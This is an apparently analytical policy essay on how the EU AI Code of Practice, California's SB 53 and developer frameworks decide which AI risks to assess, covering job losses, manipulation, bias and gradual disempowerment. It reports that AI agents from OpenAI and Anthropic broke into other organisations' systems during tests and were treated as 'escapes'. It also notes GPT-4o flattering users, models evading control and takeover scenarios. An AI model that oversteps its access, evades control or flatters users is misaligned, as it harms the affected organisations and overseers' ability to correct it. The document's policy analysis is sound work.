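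The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Of the seven large developers compared earlier, only Meta is not listed.

### How signatories identify risks

Measure 2.1 of the EU Code tells signatories how to decide which risks to assess. It has a fixed part and an open-ended part. The fixed part consists of four "specified systemic risks", listed in Appendix 1.4, which a signatory must always assess:

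- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

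In the open-ended part, the signatory compiles its own list of risks that the model could pose. It starts from the five types in Appendix 1.1:

- "Risks to public health"
- "Risks to safety"
- "Risks to public security"
- "Risks to fundamental rights"
- "Risks to society as a whole"

These types are so broad that almost any serious harm would fit one of them. The appendix therefore adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The examples also include discrimination, privacy and the environment, although the International AI Safety Report dropped its sections on all three in 2026. The list is closer to the report's January 2025 edition, which came out six months before the Code. This similarity is weak evidence that the report influenced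 the Code, because the AI Act already lists fundamental rights, democracy and environmental protection among its aims.

When compiling the list, the signatory must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including any serious incidents. It must also consider more general evidence and information from certain outside bodies.

The signatory then analyses each risk on its list. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk in the EU sense. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. Six further characteristics, such as harm that comes quickly or is hard to reverse, count towards treating a risk as systemic.

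The analysis also covers the sources of each risk. Appendix 1.3 lists many, including discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and the number of users. The EU Code thus treats unreliability, which has its own section in the International AI Safety Report, as a possible cause of a systemic risk.

Finally, the signatory decides which of the risks on its list are systemic, and it can drop the others. It has to treat the systemic risks in much the same way as the four compulsory ones, by writing scenarios of how the harm might come about, evaluating the model, estimating the risk and deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

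### Mass job losses as an example

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that might put many office workers out of a job. Appendix 1.1 includes economic security among its examples, though not unemployment, and mass unemployment would clearly be a risk to society as a whole. The signatory would therefore find it hard to justify leaving job losses off its initial list.

Two of the three essential characteristics are also easy to show. Millions of job losses would have a significant impact on the EU market, and the effect could spread through the many products that other companies build on the model.

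The signatory's best chance to drop the risk lies in the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatory could argue that job losses come from AI in general, not from the abilities that set the most advanced models apart. A call centre, for example, may need only a model that can answer routine questions, and last year's models can already do that. If the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, accepted this argument, the signatory could drop the risk however many jobs were at stake.

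However, more advanced models can work for longer without supervision, so they may threaten jobs that earlier models could not do. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed, the employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI first opened when models were much weaker than today's, which suggests that job losses do not depend on the most advanced models. The gap has kept widening as models have improved, which could mean that better models threaten more jobs, but wider use of AI could explain it just as well.

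The Code's six contributing characteristics do not settle the matter either. The risk of job losses grows with the model's reach, which counts in favour of keeping it. However, the Code gives more weight to risks that materialise rapidly or that a few people can trigger, and jobs disappear slowly, through the decisions of thousands of firms. The Code also does not specify how many of the six characteristics are enough.

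Samwald and colleagues limited how far a signatory can exploit this vagueness. Signatories agree to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where it is unclear. They also recognise a precautionary principle, under which they should consider current trends in adoption when the scientific data are incomplete. A signatory would find it hard to defend a decision not to track job losses if it had not looked at how quickly employers were adopting its models.

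A threat to democratic processes is harder to drop because part of it falls under harmful manipulation. If a party could use the model to deceive millions of voters, the signatory would have to assess that possibility. But if people who write with the same chatbot gradually adopted its opinions without anyone intending it, that would not obviously be a "strategic distortion" of beliefs. The signatory would then consider it under the open-ended part, and could again argue that older models have the same effect.

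### The dispute over optional risks

How to treat these broader risks was one of the most contentious points in the drafting. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", such as those to infrastructure and fundamental rights. Critics objected that this made it optional for developers to consider serious harms like large-scale discrimination. The third draft, of March 2025, still had a list of risks for "potential consideration".

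Civil society groups criticized this arrangement in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025). They pointed out that external assessors, too, would examine only the risks that the developer had identified. Companies building on the model might not get information about other risks, because the developer could argue that it had no duty to share findings on optional risks it had not selected.

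CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the condition about high-impact capabilities would exclude threats to fundamental rights that do not come from a model's greater sophistication. For example, a widely used model might discriminate against job applicants because of its training data. An older model could do the same, so this harm would not meet the condition.

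The condition is sensible because imposing the heaviest duties on a few leading developers may do little to reduce a risk that is the same for every model. The condition also comes from the definition in the AI Act, so the drafters of a voluntary code could not remove it.

The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Signatories now have to draw on the broader examples when they compile their lists, whereas the third draft listed such risks only for potential consideration. But the condition on high-impact capabilities remained, so CDT's second objection still applies. Under the EU Code, signatories must consider a risk like discrimination, but they may not have to test for it.

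### How the report could enter the process

Neither Measure 2.1 nor Appendix 1 mentions the International AI Safety Report. The clause on outside information covers information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts (which advises on the AI Act and is separate from the UN panel) and other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". The only example given is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI.

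The UK AI Security Institute belongs to that network and hosts the report's secretariat. But the network did not produce the report, so the report would need its own endorsement. The AI Office does not appear to have given one, and the European Commission's page on the EU Code mentions no endorsed initiatives.

An endorsement would require signatories to take the report into account when compiling their lists of risks, so a company could no longer ignore the section on human autonomy. But the company could still conclude that users' dependence on chatbots was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

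Even if the report is not endorsed, signatories might still consider it. Measure 2.1 requires them to consider general evidence about risks, and literature reviews are one of the suggested ways to gather it. A competent review would almost certainly find the report, but signatories largely choose their own methods and sources. The Scientific Panel could also send signatories a finding from the report, which they would then have to consider.

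None of these routes would make a new risk compulsory. That would require revising the EU Code to add the risk to the four in Appendix 1.4. According to the appendix, its list takes account of "international approaches", and it cites a recital of the AI Act that describes them. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report was published, so the recital cannot be based on the report's findings.

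Some people worked on both the report and the EU Code. Bengio chaired the Code's drafting group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first full edition, was one of his vice-chairs. A different group, led by Matthias Samwald, worked on identifying risks. Bengio and Privitera could easily have brought ideas from one document to the other, but their roles do not show that they shaped the Code's list of risks.

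### California's narrower definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

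- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The table compares the eight risks in the report's 2026 edition with the EU Code and SB 53. The California entries assume the harm is large enough to meet the law's definition.

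| Risk in the 2026 report | EU Code: must assess | EU Code: closest example to consider | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | – | False content, sexual images made without consent | Only crimes such as theft or extortion that a model commits without oversight |
| Influence and manipulation | Yes | Democratic processes | – |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Critical infrastructure | Only without meaningful human oversight |
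| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Public health | Yes, for expert-level help with weapons |
| Reliability challenges | – | Major accidents | – |
| Loss of control | Yes | – | Yes, if a model evades control |
| Labour market impacts | – | Economic security | – |
| Risks to human autonomy | – | Public mental health | – |

Four of the eight risks fall wholly outside California's definition. Some are excluded because of the kind of conduct involved. If a faulty model gave 60 hospital patients the wrong dose of a medicine in one incident, the number of injuries could be high enough to meet the definition, but the statute does not list dosing errors. Job losses and emotional dependence usually don't result from a single incident, which the definition requires.

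The definition also leaves out most of the cyberattacks for which the report has evidence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the February edition found AI mainly helped attackers with the early stages of an attack and was not yet carrying out whole attacks alone. A gang that uses a model to write malicious code is still directing the attack. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much closer to what California's legislators had in mind, although the known damage was far below the statute's minimum.

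SB 53 gives an outside catalogue of risks even less force than the EU Code does. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, but the International AI Safety Report is a review of evidence, not a standard. Each year, a state department must also consider the scientific literature and recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk". If the next edition of the report added a ninth risk, California's legislators would have to amend SB 53 to cover it.

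California's law may even discourage developers from listing more risks, because the state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. A company that voluntarily added a commitment on job losses would risk a fine for breaking it, while a competitor without that commitment would not.

### What signatories have added

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 clearly draws on both sets of rules. Its categories for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control correspond to the four compulsory risks in the EU Code. Its definition of loss of control uses almost exactly the EU wording. The crimes named in that definition and the framework's minimum scale of harm match those in SB 53.

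Manipulation is the best test of whether law changed the list, because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion a year earlier and SB 53 does not cover it. The EU Code is the obvious explanation for manipulation's return, but manipulation has no thresholds, so it is still not a tracked category.

The evidence is less clear for other signatories. Google DeepMind announced its manipulation threshold two months after the EU Code came out, but it had published research on manipulation well before then. Anthropic has to assess cyber offence and manipulation to comply with the EU Code, yet its Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 has no threshold for either. A developer's voluntary policy can therefore list fewer risks than the developer must assess by law.

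Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy contains a risk that appears to come from the open-ended part of Measure 2.1, such as job losses, discrimination or harm to the environment. Cohere's framework lists discrimination, but it dates from early 2025, before the final Code. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance would fit under public mental health, but the company developed it after its own problems with ChatGPT.

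Signatories may have considered more risks than they publish. They have to give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, but the public cannot see which risks a company listed at first and then dropped. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI considered mass job losses and left them out for good reasons, or barely looked at them.

### The signatories' taskforce

The AI Office chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the EU Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing how a model is used after release can help developers assess systemic risks. This could matter for the broader risks, because tests before release reveal little about effects that develop slowly. For example, a developer might notice from its usage data that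 a growing share of teenagers were talking to its chatbot for hours every night.

The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to continue advancing its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said developers should rely on them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without that limit, one developer's careless release could give all the others a reason to relax their standards.

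The EU Code also encourages some cooperation on forecasts. For each risk with defined tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may base this estimate on surveys and forecasts produced with other developers. Pooled forecasts could be more reliable than one company's estimate, but signatories make them only for risks they have already decided to assess.

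### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission's announcement, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks among the large-scale harms that developers must address. The EU Code requires signatories to consider fundamental rights only in its open-ended part, so the Commission may expect more of signatories than the fixed list suggests.

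The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and divides them into two groups. One group concerned model security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

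Enforcement has since focused on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *AI must remain under human direction* but could not verify. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

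Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales. It exempts some research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers tests inside a company. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

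All of this concerns cyberattacks and loss of control, which signatories must assess anyway. None of the publicly described requests is about why a company dropped a risk from its initial list. The AI Office could ask signatories for those lists and their reasons for dropping any risks, then judge whether they had seriously considered job losses or discrimination.

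## Why systemic risks rarely become tracked categories

Developers reserve their safety frameworks for severe harm, usually sudden or irreversible. This is the most common reason they leave a risk untracked, since most untracked risks do too little harm in any single event to meet that standard. Job losses, for example, build up over years, and a biased hiring tool rejects applicants one at a time. Critics think the standard leaves out slow harms that could be just as serious.

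### OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chooses. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
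- **Severe:** in a plausible scenario, thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would put it right.

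OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not explain how it fares against each one, and the framework does not discuss job losses or market concentration. The table below applies the criteria to the eight risks in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and to market concentration from the 2025 edition. The judgements are not OpenAI's, and "arguable" means that reasonable assessors could disagree.

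| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influence and manipulation | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability challenges | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes |
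| Loss of control | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | Yes | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Risks to human autonomy | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, for a breakdown |

Only the 2026 edition's two systemic risks, job losses and risks to human autonomy, clearly fail the last criterion. Crime and reliability fail for other reasons. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice and empties her father's bank account does immediate harm, but far too little to count as severe. An AI system that misjudged demand on a power grid could cause a blackout, but faulty software could already do that in 2021.

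Whether job losses count as severe depends on how the damage is counted. If, hypothetically, five million people each lost $50,000 a year in earnings, the total would be $250 billion a year, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm. But much of that money would go to employers and their customers through lower costs, and OpenAI does not say whether such a transfer counts as damage.

Market concentration could cause harm sudden enough for OpenAI to track. If hundreds of hospitals used the same model and it broke down, they would notice within the hour. But OpenAI tests a model's capabilities, and the number of hospitals using it is not one of them.

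OpenAI has applied the criteria flexibly to at least one risk. It tracks AI self-improvement because much faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which only vaguely describes how people would be harmed. A mass unemployment scenario could easily be as specific.

A risk that fails the criteria for tracking can still become a research category if it has the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear weapons are a research category, partly because they are hard to study. Job losses and risks to human autonomy are also hard to measure, but they are not research categories.

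OpenAI added the criteria in April 2025, more than a year after it began tracking weapons and cyberattacks, so they may partly justify a list it already had. The criteria may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to revise its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

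### The scope of other frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes six large developers, says frameworks are most useful for risks where a frontier model adds to the risk compared with existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. These four features correspond to all of OpenAI's criteria except measurability.

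According to the Forum, Meta looks for capabilities that are "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". It then rates the model's potential to enable a catastrophe if released as planned, so the same model could get a higher rating as a free download than as a service on Meta's servers. This method suits an attack on a water company, but it is hard to apply to job losses that occur because thousands of firms each hire a few fewer graduates, since there is no attacker.

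Anthropic's scope is looser. One of its examples of a catastrophe is the destabilisation of global systems, which could include mass unemployment, but none of its thresholds depends on employment. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation even though Google expects the harm to develop more slowly than harm from weapons or cyberattacks. The companies therefore agree more about how severe a tracked harm must be than about how quickly it must develop.

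### One model's test and many models' effects

Developers assess their own models, usually one at a time, while systemic harm adds up across every model in use. Suppose a country can find new work for 150,000 displaced office workers a year. Six developers each promise to hold back any model that would eliminate more than 50,000 jobs a year, and each releases one that eliminates 40,000. All six have kept their promise, but 240,000 people have lost their jobs. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

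The developers could divide the 150,000 into six allowances of 25,000. But a developer with 2% of customers would then have the same allowance as one with 50%, and a seventh company could enter the market at any time.

It would also be hard to say how much of the total each developer had caused. If one of the six withdrew its model, most of its customers would buy from the other five, and the withdrawal might save only 5,000 jobs. Each developer could then truthfully claim that its model made a difference of only 5,000 jobs. The six differences together add up to 30,000, an eighth of the jobs lost.

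Small increases in risk can also accumulate. In their section on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues warn that the added risk of each release may look acceptable while the total grows substantially. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". If each release increased a risk by 5%, the risk would be 63% greater after ten releases.

A developer can avoid risk creep by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021 in its biological threshold. The Forum worries that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. OpenAI therefore has a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the other company. The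 clause does not cover a case in which six individually acceptable releases create an unacceptable total risk.

However, tracked risks accumulate across developers too. If six models each had an independent 1% chance of enabling a biological attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be almost 6%. Developers still track biological weapons because testing a single model can reveal a danger that would be disastrous by itself.

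A framework can rely on more than pre-release tests. In the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are best addressed by monitoring after release, and it has set no tiers for them. But one of OpenAI's signs of "Critical" self-improvement is that AI progress has already run at five times its 2024 speed for several months. That threshold is based on something that has already happened in the world. A developer could write a similar one for employment, though it would have problems of delay and attribution.

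### Safeguards on outputs and access

When OpenAI announced the criteria, it described tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", so having safeguards is almost a sixth criterion.

The framework covers safeguards for two main ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user might exploit it, so OpenAI can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use, or give access only to people it trusts. Or the model itself might be misaligned, so OpenAI can limit what it can do alone and monitor its actions. Neither set of safeguards fits an employer who replaces ten clerks with a model that does what he asks, because the employer isn't malicious and the model isn't misaligned.

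The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published, recommends defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one layer can stop what another misses. But it adds that such methods are "not generally sufficient to manage more complex systemic risks", because they focus on accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. For example, a second filter can catch a request for a pathogen that the first one missed, but it doesn't help when the risk comes from requests that both filters ought to allow.

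The 2026 edition extends defence in depth to all of society. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks come from "cascading effects beyond any developers' control", and they give examples of measures other institutions can take, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or teaching media literacy. They say labour market risks also call for resilience, but their table of examples covers only the four kinds of malicious use and some general measures.

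However, OpenAI has sometimes tracked a risk even when it lacked safeguards against it. At the "High" level of self-improvement, its framework requires only security controls, which make a model harder to steal but do not slow down AI research. At the "Critical" level of every tracked category, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can make that promise before it knows how to make a model safe, so it could make the same promise about job losses.

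Some of OpenAI's commitments also reach beyond its own products. Its guidelines for the most dangerous biological capabilities include contributing to pandemic preparedness, and those for cyberattacks include contributing to better defence policies. A framework could similarly commit a developer to helping governments prepare for unemployment.

### Harm from intended, profitable use

A developer can refuse to help terrorists and still sell its model to everyone else. But job losses come from paying customers' ordinary use of the model, and market concentration comes partly from growth in the number of customers, so a threshold for either would require the company to limit its own success.

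This gives developers a motive to leave such risks out, but none has cited lost revenue as the reason in a framework or announcement. Commercial cost alone is also a poor predictor of what developers will track. Automating AI research is among the most valuable things a model could do for OpenAI, and the company tracks it. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold over security concerns, and had also paused a significant number of research workloads related to cybersecurity or to its model Astra.

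Pausing over cyberattacks has a foreseeable end, however, because OpenAI can resume the work and sell the result once its security is good enough. No safeguard would let it sell the same automation to employers and guarantee that they kept their staff. Preventing job losses therefore conflicts with revenue for longer, and this conflict probably matters most for risks that a developer can address effectively only by selling less.

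### A report without thresholds

The International AI Safety Report gives a developer little that it could copy directly into a framework. Bengio and colleagues leave policymakers to decide which risks to prioritise, and name this as one of their key challenges. They also say that evidence is lacking on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks.

The International AI Safety Report's section on human autonomy describes studies of critical thinking and companion apps. A safety team that read it would still have to decide how much dependence is too much, how to test for it, and what to do if the test found it.

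This helps explain why the report has so little visible effect on frameworks, but not why developers track some of the risks it describes and omit others. The report recommends no threshold for biological weapons either, but developers worked out their own, and the earliest of these predate the report.

### How well the explanations fit the cases

The table checks the explanations against six risks that developers do not track or track only partly. "Fits" means the case supports the explanation, and "contradicts" means developers omit the risk even though the obstacle is largely absent. The table omits the report's lack of thresholds because this applies to every case.

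| Case | Harm is not sudden and severe | One model's test cannot reveal it | Safeguards do little | Harm comes from profitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Human autonomy | Fits | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Market concentration | Contradicts, for a breakdown | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Manipulation | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly contradicts |
| Bias | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts |
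| Abusive sexual images | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts |

Bias and abusive images are useful control cases because neither depends on a society-wide mechanism to cause harm. A developer can test one model for either before release, and can retrain a biased model or block requests for nude pictures of a colleague. The large developers do not want these outputs, which embarrass them and put off business customers. If poor tests, weak safeguards or lost revenue were the main reason for omitting risks, these two should have been among the first to get thresholds.

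Leaving bias untracked fits the stated rule, because each incident is far too small to qualify and the frameworks have no method of adding incidents up. Bias is therefore more like job losses than the 2025 edition suggests by classing it as a malfunction.

Job losses fit every explanation, so they cannot show which one matters most, but the other two systemic cases are more informative. OpenAI can test for emotional reliance and has made bad replies much rarer, but it still sets no threshold. This suggests that severity and speed matter more than the lack of a test. A breakdown of a widely used model could be sudden and severe, so those criteria do not exclude it. The better explanation for why it is not tracked is that testing a model does not reveal who depends on it, and the developer profits from that dependence.

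Developers must use considerable judgement to apply the rule, as their decisions on manipulation show. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both concentrate on severe harm, but within six months of each other they made opposite decisions about whether to track manipulation. Commercial motives do not explain the difference well, since OpenAI already restricted the use of its products for political campaigning.

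These are judgements about six cases, and companies may have had reasons they never published. A better test would be possible if developers began to track slow or scattered harms. If developers then set thresholds for bias but not for job losses, the conflict with revenue would look more important than it does now.

### The defence of narrow frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum defends short lists by distinguishing manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. It says many developers have broader policies for ordinary risks, and that frameworks add scrutiny where conventional methods may not be enough. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, made the same argument in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). She said the company's framework is for catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

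Other industries and governments also reserve special measures for the worst cases. The Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, in which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Sorting risks by severity lets an organisation put most of its effort where the possible harm is greatest. A developer that could delay a release over any of twenty risks might test all of them superficially, or set the thresholds so high that none was ever reached.

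The Forum's best argument is that some harms happen too fast to correct. A company that waits for evidence of an engineered pandemic will act too late, so it has to rely on a forecast. Slower harms are manageable because the company can release the model, watch what happens and correct mistakes. For example, OpenAI noticed within three days that its GPT-4o update was flattering users, and then restored the old version.

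But a risk is manageable only if somebody notices the harm and can reverse it. Economists documented the employment gap for young workers almost three years after ChatGPT's release and still disagree about its cause. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but changing a model would not repair an entry-level job market. The defence of narrow frameworks depends on whether people use the time that slow-moving harms give them to respond.

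There is also a good case for leaving these risks to governments. How many jobs a country should give up for cheaper services is a political question, and a company in San Francisco has no mandate to answer it for people in other countries. Governments can also raise taxes, retrain workers, pay benefits and break up companies. The Forum adds that severe risks such as weapons are widely recognised across countries, while cultural differences may affect how people see other risks.

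This argument supports a division of labour, but governments cannot do their part without information that only developers have. A developer could leave the decision to elected politicians and still measure how its models affect work or dependence. The Forum's members wrote the frameworks it defends, so its view of what belongs in them is not independent.

### Starting from the known risks

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets the company's criteria. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, proposes the opposite default in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Developers would start with the risks in published research and exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. They would have to justify and document each exclusion.

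Job losses would stay on the list because economists disagree about how large they will be. Risks to human autonomy would also stay, because the evidence is mixed. The International AI Safety Report could be one of the starting lists. It would then affect developers directly, because a company that ignored one of its sections would have to explain why.

Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside any existing list. For each important risk, the developer would describe step by step how the harm might happen, then set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed. Their example is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

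In the long term, they want developers to express the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This would treat frequent, smaller harms differently from OpenAI's criteria. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another gives wrong medical advice that kills 20 people every year. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year from the first and 20 from the second. OpenAI's criteria would cover only the first, while a limit on expected deaths would cover both. (The numbers are invented, and a government might reasonably give extra weight to a single disaster.)

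To apply the tolerance, the developer pairs an indicator of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on hacking tasks, with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. When the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, or development has to stop until it does.

That last step is hard to apply to systemic risks. A developer could measure how much office work a model can do, but it has no safeguard that it could evaluate by the number of jobs saved. Applied literally, the method would require the developer to stop developing better office software. Few governments would want that, so the proposal is more convincing as a way to decide which risks a developer must analyse than as a rule for how to respond to them.

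Campos and colleagues compare the frameworks with long-established practice elsewhere. A review of risk management that they cite found five steps common to most industries: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and monitoring the results. They argue that AI companies depart from these norms without clear justification, notably by failing to identify risks systematically or to define an acceptable level of risk. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that the frameworks do not fully align with international risk management standards. (One of SaferAI's authors, Malcolm Murray, is also a chapter lead of the 2026 edition.)

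The comparison with other industries only partly supports longer lists, because safety engineering mostly deals with accidents. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but that limit does not make an aircraft maker responsible for how cheap flights affect a seaside town. Campos and colleagues also think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. They therefore agree with the defenders of narrow frameworks that a company should not decide alone how much risk society accepts. The two sides differ on what a company should do in the meantime, and Campos and colleagues would have it set a limit openly and consult the public.

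### Gradual and accumulative harm

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in defence of narrow frameworks, that slow harms are less dangerous because people can correct them. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, create and take part. As AI takes over those roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

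For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes has a practical reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from a few highly automated companies. Voters could still demand good schools, but they would have less bargaining power, and companies might also use AI to influence them. Losing influence in one area could make it harder for people to regain it in another, until they could no longer reverse the losses.

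If the argument is right, job losses and weakened human autonomy could meet the second half of OpenAI's last criterion, because the harm would be irremediable, though not instantaneous. The "No" entries for these two risks in the first table therefore depend on the assumption that institutions will still be able to respond.

The argument depends on that assumption. Governments have sometimes extended rights and benefits to people with little economic power, such as pensioners, which suggests that laws and moral beliefs also matter. But pensioners vote, and most live among relatives and former colleagues who still work. The argument rests mainly on theory and historical comparison, and nobody has yet shown how far automation would have to go before a country lost the ability to change course.

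Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. For example, manipulation might reduce trust in the news and job losses might strain public finances, so that a later cyberattack does far more damage than it would have ten years earlier.

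This is a problem for any framework that examines risks separately. Each of those disruptions could fall below the minimum for severe harm, and the cyberattack might look manageable to a developer that assumed a healthy society. But the idea is hard to test, because almost any bad trend could count as a sign of weakening. Researchers would have to say in advance which measurements would show that a society was becoming more resilient.

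Kasirzadeh belongs to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as do Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. That edition has no separate heading for either idea, although its sections on labour markets and human autonomy cover parts of the same problem.

Neither paper gives a score at which a developer should delay a model, and a threshold for gradual disempowerment would currently be guesswork. OpenAI's research categories would be a better fit, because the company could add job losses or human autonomy without claiming to know what level is dangerous. For risks in these categories, OpenAI promises to develop scenarios of harm, work on ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible. The commitment would be weak, since no result would automatically delay a release, but OpenAI would at least have to keep looking for a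 measurement that could justify a stronger commitment.
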